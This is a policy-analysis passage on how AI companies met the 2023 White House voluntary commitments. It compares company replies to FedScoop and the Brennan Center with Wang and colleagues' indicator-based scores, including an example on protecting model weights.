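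The new pledge addresses one weakness of the 2023 commitments by calling for independent audits. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step in many ways, while Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. The pledge also calls for progress reports on companies' internal controls, but it directs them to independent committees of the companies' own boards.

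## What did outside questions and scoring add to the companies' own accounts?

Between July 2024 and January 2025, journalists and researchers asked the signatories directly about the White House commitments. The signatories' answers included new details and a few admissions, some from companies that had published very little. Wang and colleagues instead scored all sixteen companies on their public documents, which makes the companies much easier to compare.

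### Who answered

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the first seven signatories for the pledge's first anniversary, in July 2024. All but Inflection replied, according to Wang and colleagues. Heikkilä found evidence of work on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, flaw reporting and model reports.

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop, a news site about government technology, asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stick to the pledges. *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports clear assurances only from Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia. OpenAI said it would work with the new administration and pointed to two tweets in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump and stressed the importance of American leadership in AI. IBM used its statement to oppose mandatory outside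 audits.

In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked companies what they had done under each numbered commitment. It also asked about a separate accord on AI in elections, which some of them had signed. Twelve companies replied, including seven White House signatories, and the Center published their emails, starting with one from Amazon (2025).

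| Signatory | Will it keep the pledges? (FedScoop) | What has it done? (Brennan Center) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Yes | Answered by commitment |
| Scale AI | Yes | No published reply |
| Nvidia | Position unchanged | No published reply |
| OpenAI | General statement | Answered by commitment |
| Amazon | General statement | General account |
| IBM, Salesforce | General statement | No published reply |
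| Microsoft | Declined to comment | Election accord only |
| Anthropic | Declined to comment | No published reply |
| Google, Palantir | No reported answer | Answered by commitment |
| Stability AI | No reported answer | General account |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Meta | No reported answer | No published reply |

A company's willingness to reaffirm the pledges was a poor guide to its record. The three companies that reaffirmed them most clearly all scored 50% or less in Wang and colleagues' study, while Anthropic, which declined to comment, scored 80%.

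The Brennan Center told companies that it would assess their progress on both the White House commitments and the election accord. Its report, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), rated only their progress on the election accord and accepted their claims without checking them. The companies' emails about the White House commitments are therefore also self-reports, though written in answer to outside questions.

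### What the companies disclosed when asked

OpenAI's email reports on each commitment separately, unlike the update the company published a few weeks later for the Paris summit. The update shares wording about system cards with the email's entry on commitment six, so OpenAI probably reused text it had written about the White House commitments.

OpenAI also wrote in the email that it had started a working group within the Frontier Model Forum to let AI companies warn each other confidentially about dangerous abilities. This is close to commitment two, on information sharing, although OpenAI listed it under commitment four. But OpenAI wrote that the mechanism "will aim to" allow such warnings, so the companies had apparently not finished it eighteen months after signing.

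Google filled one gap in its 2023 report by citing model cards and technical reports for Gemini and Gemma under commitment six. It also answered commitments three and four separately this time, making it clearer that it still had little to report about protecting model weights.

Inflection was the most candid company. It admitted that it had no formal watermarking system and was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models. It also wrote that it planned to publish regular reports on its systems' abilities and limits. These disclosures are useful, especially since the Brennan Center had found no earlier statement by Inflection about its progress.

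Stability AI said it hired its first chief information security officer in March 2024 and set up an internal red-teaming programme that June, nine months after signing. These steps clearly came after the pledge, unlike much of what Google listed in 2023, but Stability AI may have been catching up with larger competitors.

Amazon wrote that it had tested its Nova models in-house and worked with other companies on methods for testing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its passage on security mostly covers customers' data and does not explain how Amazon protects its own unreleased model weights. Palantir pointed out that it mainly builds software around other companies' models, so much of the pledge hardly applied to it. Microsoft described its election work at length but did not address the White House commitments.

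### Disputes over bug bounties and self-replication

Journalists also put specific criticisms to the companies. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, took most of its criticisms from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed companies' safety efforts for the website AI Lab Watch.

Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, even though commitment four covers unsafe behaviour by AI systems. Transformer reports no reply from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues, however, gave OpenAI credit for expanding its bounty to "model issues". OpenAI's email to the Brennan Center describes rewards of $200 to $20,000 for "vulnerabilities in our systems", which could include a model's behaviour or only the software around it.

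He also said that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. But he thought the three companies technically complied, because the commitment is so vague that a bounty with many exclusions arguably meets it. Transformer reports no reply from the companies on this point.

Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a test that commitment one requires. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company had not specifically tested for this, but said it had tested whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor to self-replication. Transformer reports no reply from Microsoft. Wang and colleagues later found no public evidence of self-replication tests at either company.

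Meta's answer describes the risk reasonably, since a model that can't break into computers would be less able to spread. It is a weaker defence of Meta's compliance, because the text lists hacking and self-replication separately. Meta might have done better to argue that its models were not powerful enough to be covered by the July scope clause, but Transformer does not report that it made this argument.

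Transformer also repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Transformer gives no reply from OpenAI here either. OpenAI later told the Brennan Center that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o. Both accounts could be true, because the number of testers does not show how long they had or whether OpenAI waited for their findings.

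### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues used the White House's wording to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Commitment seven, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Each indicator was worth one point.

The researchers searched documents that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. About half the final scores are ones, so two people guessing at random would have agreed roughly half the time. The scorers did much better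 than that, but their disagreement on almost a quarter of the scores suggests that the commitments are hard to interpret.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Salesforce scored 50% and Apple 13%, and the average was 53%. These totals are calculated from the paper's individual scores, but its text gives higher totals for Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before it.

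The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Membership earned each of them two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Those two points added only about seven percentage points to a member's score, and the lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, were thirteen percentage points ahead of IBM, the highest-scoring non-member. The members would therefore still have led on this measure without the two points, which are not evidence that any company passed on a particular warning.

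The study is most useful where it compares a company's claims with the wording of the pledge. Salesforce earned no points for its 21 red-teaming exercises because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the internal ones covered the risks listed in the commitment, and could not tell how organised the external ones were. Salesforce's bug bounty also earned no points because the company did not specify that the program covered AI systems. Meta claimed to have kept the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit under that commitment only for sharing beyond public disclosure.

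### What the scores leave out

A company received a zero when the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so a zero does not mean that the company broke its promise. Stability AI received a zero for internal red-teaming because its documents did not distinguish between internal and external testing. In an email to the Brennan Center three weeks after the study's cut-off, the company described an internal programme that had been running since June.

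Some scores of one are just as uninformative. Companies whose flagship models don't produce images or sound automatically received all four points for watermarking. Inflection therefore scored 100% on commitment five, although it told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system. Salesforce received the same four points. Excluding them, it earned 11 of the remaining 26 points, or 42%. The automatic points help explain why watermarking had the highest average of any commitment, at 92%, though the seven companies that make image or sound models averaged 84%.

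The scores for commitment four are probably too harsh. Under the White House text, companies can either set up new bounties, contests or prizes, or include AI in an existing bug bounty. Wang and colleagues scored these as separate indicators, so Google lost a point for using its existing programme and Inflection lost one for having no earlier programme to expand. If either option is enough, eight companies complied and the average rises from 34% to 50%.

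The study also scores flagship models that the commitments may not cover. Microsoft lost a point because its report on Phi-4 contained no results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Phi-4 is a small model, well short of the industry frontier, so the July text probably did not require Microsoft to report on it.

Wang and colleagues blame many of these difficulties on the commitments themselves. They recommend that future pledges specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want pledges tailored to what each company does, as the separate White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse were for Meta and Microsoft. Palantir's email supports the second recommendation, since the company spent much of it explaining why the pledges did not fit its business.

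Their third recommendation is regular public reporting that outsiders can verify. They praise Anthropic's voluntary commitments page as a model because it matched the company's pledges to its actions, and they say it helped clarify overlapping pledges, including the White House commitments. The known copies of the page do not link the White House commitments to any particular action, so the researchers may have seen an earlier version.

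The scores stop at the end of 2024. A later index, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures AI developers' general transparency, not whether they keep these commitments. According to Control Plane Labs' *they asked for regulation*, the average score on the index fell from 58 to 41 in one year, and the share of companies submitting their own reports fell from 74% to 30%. OpenAI dropped from second place in 2023 to sixth in 2025. Stanford changed some of the questions and added companies for the 2025 edition, so part of the fall in the average may not reflect greater secrecy.

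### An example: protecting model weights

Commitment three had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues divided it into three indicators: security practices for model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and restricting access to the weights to staff who need them. The table summarises the evidence they found for four companies.

| Company | Security practices | Insider-threat programme | Limited access | Points |
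|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Secure research environments | None found | Internal service that controls access to weights | 2 |
| Microsoft | Security controls for models | None found | Access controls and logs of requests | 2 |
| Anthropic | Controls requiring two people, among others | Included in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Access tools, but not specifically for weights | 2 |
| Google | None found | None found | Access only for staff with a business need | 1 |

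No company earned all three points. The difference between Anthropic's and Google's scores on access is questionable. Anthropic lost the point because its policy did not tie access limits to model weights, but the study's summary of Google's evidence does not mention weights either. A stricter scorer would have given Google zero, and a more lenient one would have given Anthropic full marks.

Amazon was the only other developer to earn a point, for describing how its cloud service secures weights. The five companies therefore earned 8 of the 48 possible points, which gives the 17% average in the paper's abstract. A table in the same paper gives 23% (11 of 48) because it includes three points for Palantir, on the grounds that Palantir does not develop frontier models. But the paper's text lists Palantir among the eleven companies with zero. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 of 45, or 18%. The 17%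 figure is a better summary of what companies disclosed than the 23% figure.

The companies disclosed a little more when asked directly. Google told the Brennan Center that it stored its models within its own infrastructure, where it "can apply" its security framework, but that wording does not describe what Google actually does. OpenAI mentioned limiting access to training environments and valuable algorithmic secrets to people who needed it. Neither company mentioned an insider-threat programme.

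Inflection, which scored zero in the study, gave a more direct answer than either. It wrote that it encrypted its weights and allowed only authorised staff, who had undergone extra background checks, to handle them. Its zero reflected what it had published more than what it claimed to be doing. If it had published this answer a few weeks earlier, it might have earned two points and tied for first place on this commitment.

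Companies have a plausible reason for saying little. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about how a company protects its weights could make the weights easier to steal. A list of the staff with access to the weights, or of the behaviour that triggers an alert, would clearly help a thief. But the indicators require much less detail. Anthropic earned its insider-threat point because its policy indicated that it had a programme, which any competent attacker would assume anyway. At least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably disclose as much without increasing the risk of theft.

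Secrecy is more useful to a company with poor security, because if every company with an insider-threat programme announced it, the silent ones would stand out as easier targets. That may be a sensible reason for such a company to keep quiet, but it does not excuse its record on the commitment. The need for secrecy justifies withholding details, but not publishing nothing. A public statement that protections exist cannot show whether they work, so an outside auditor would need confidential access to find out.
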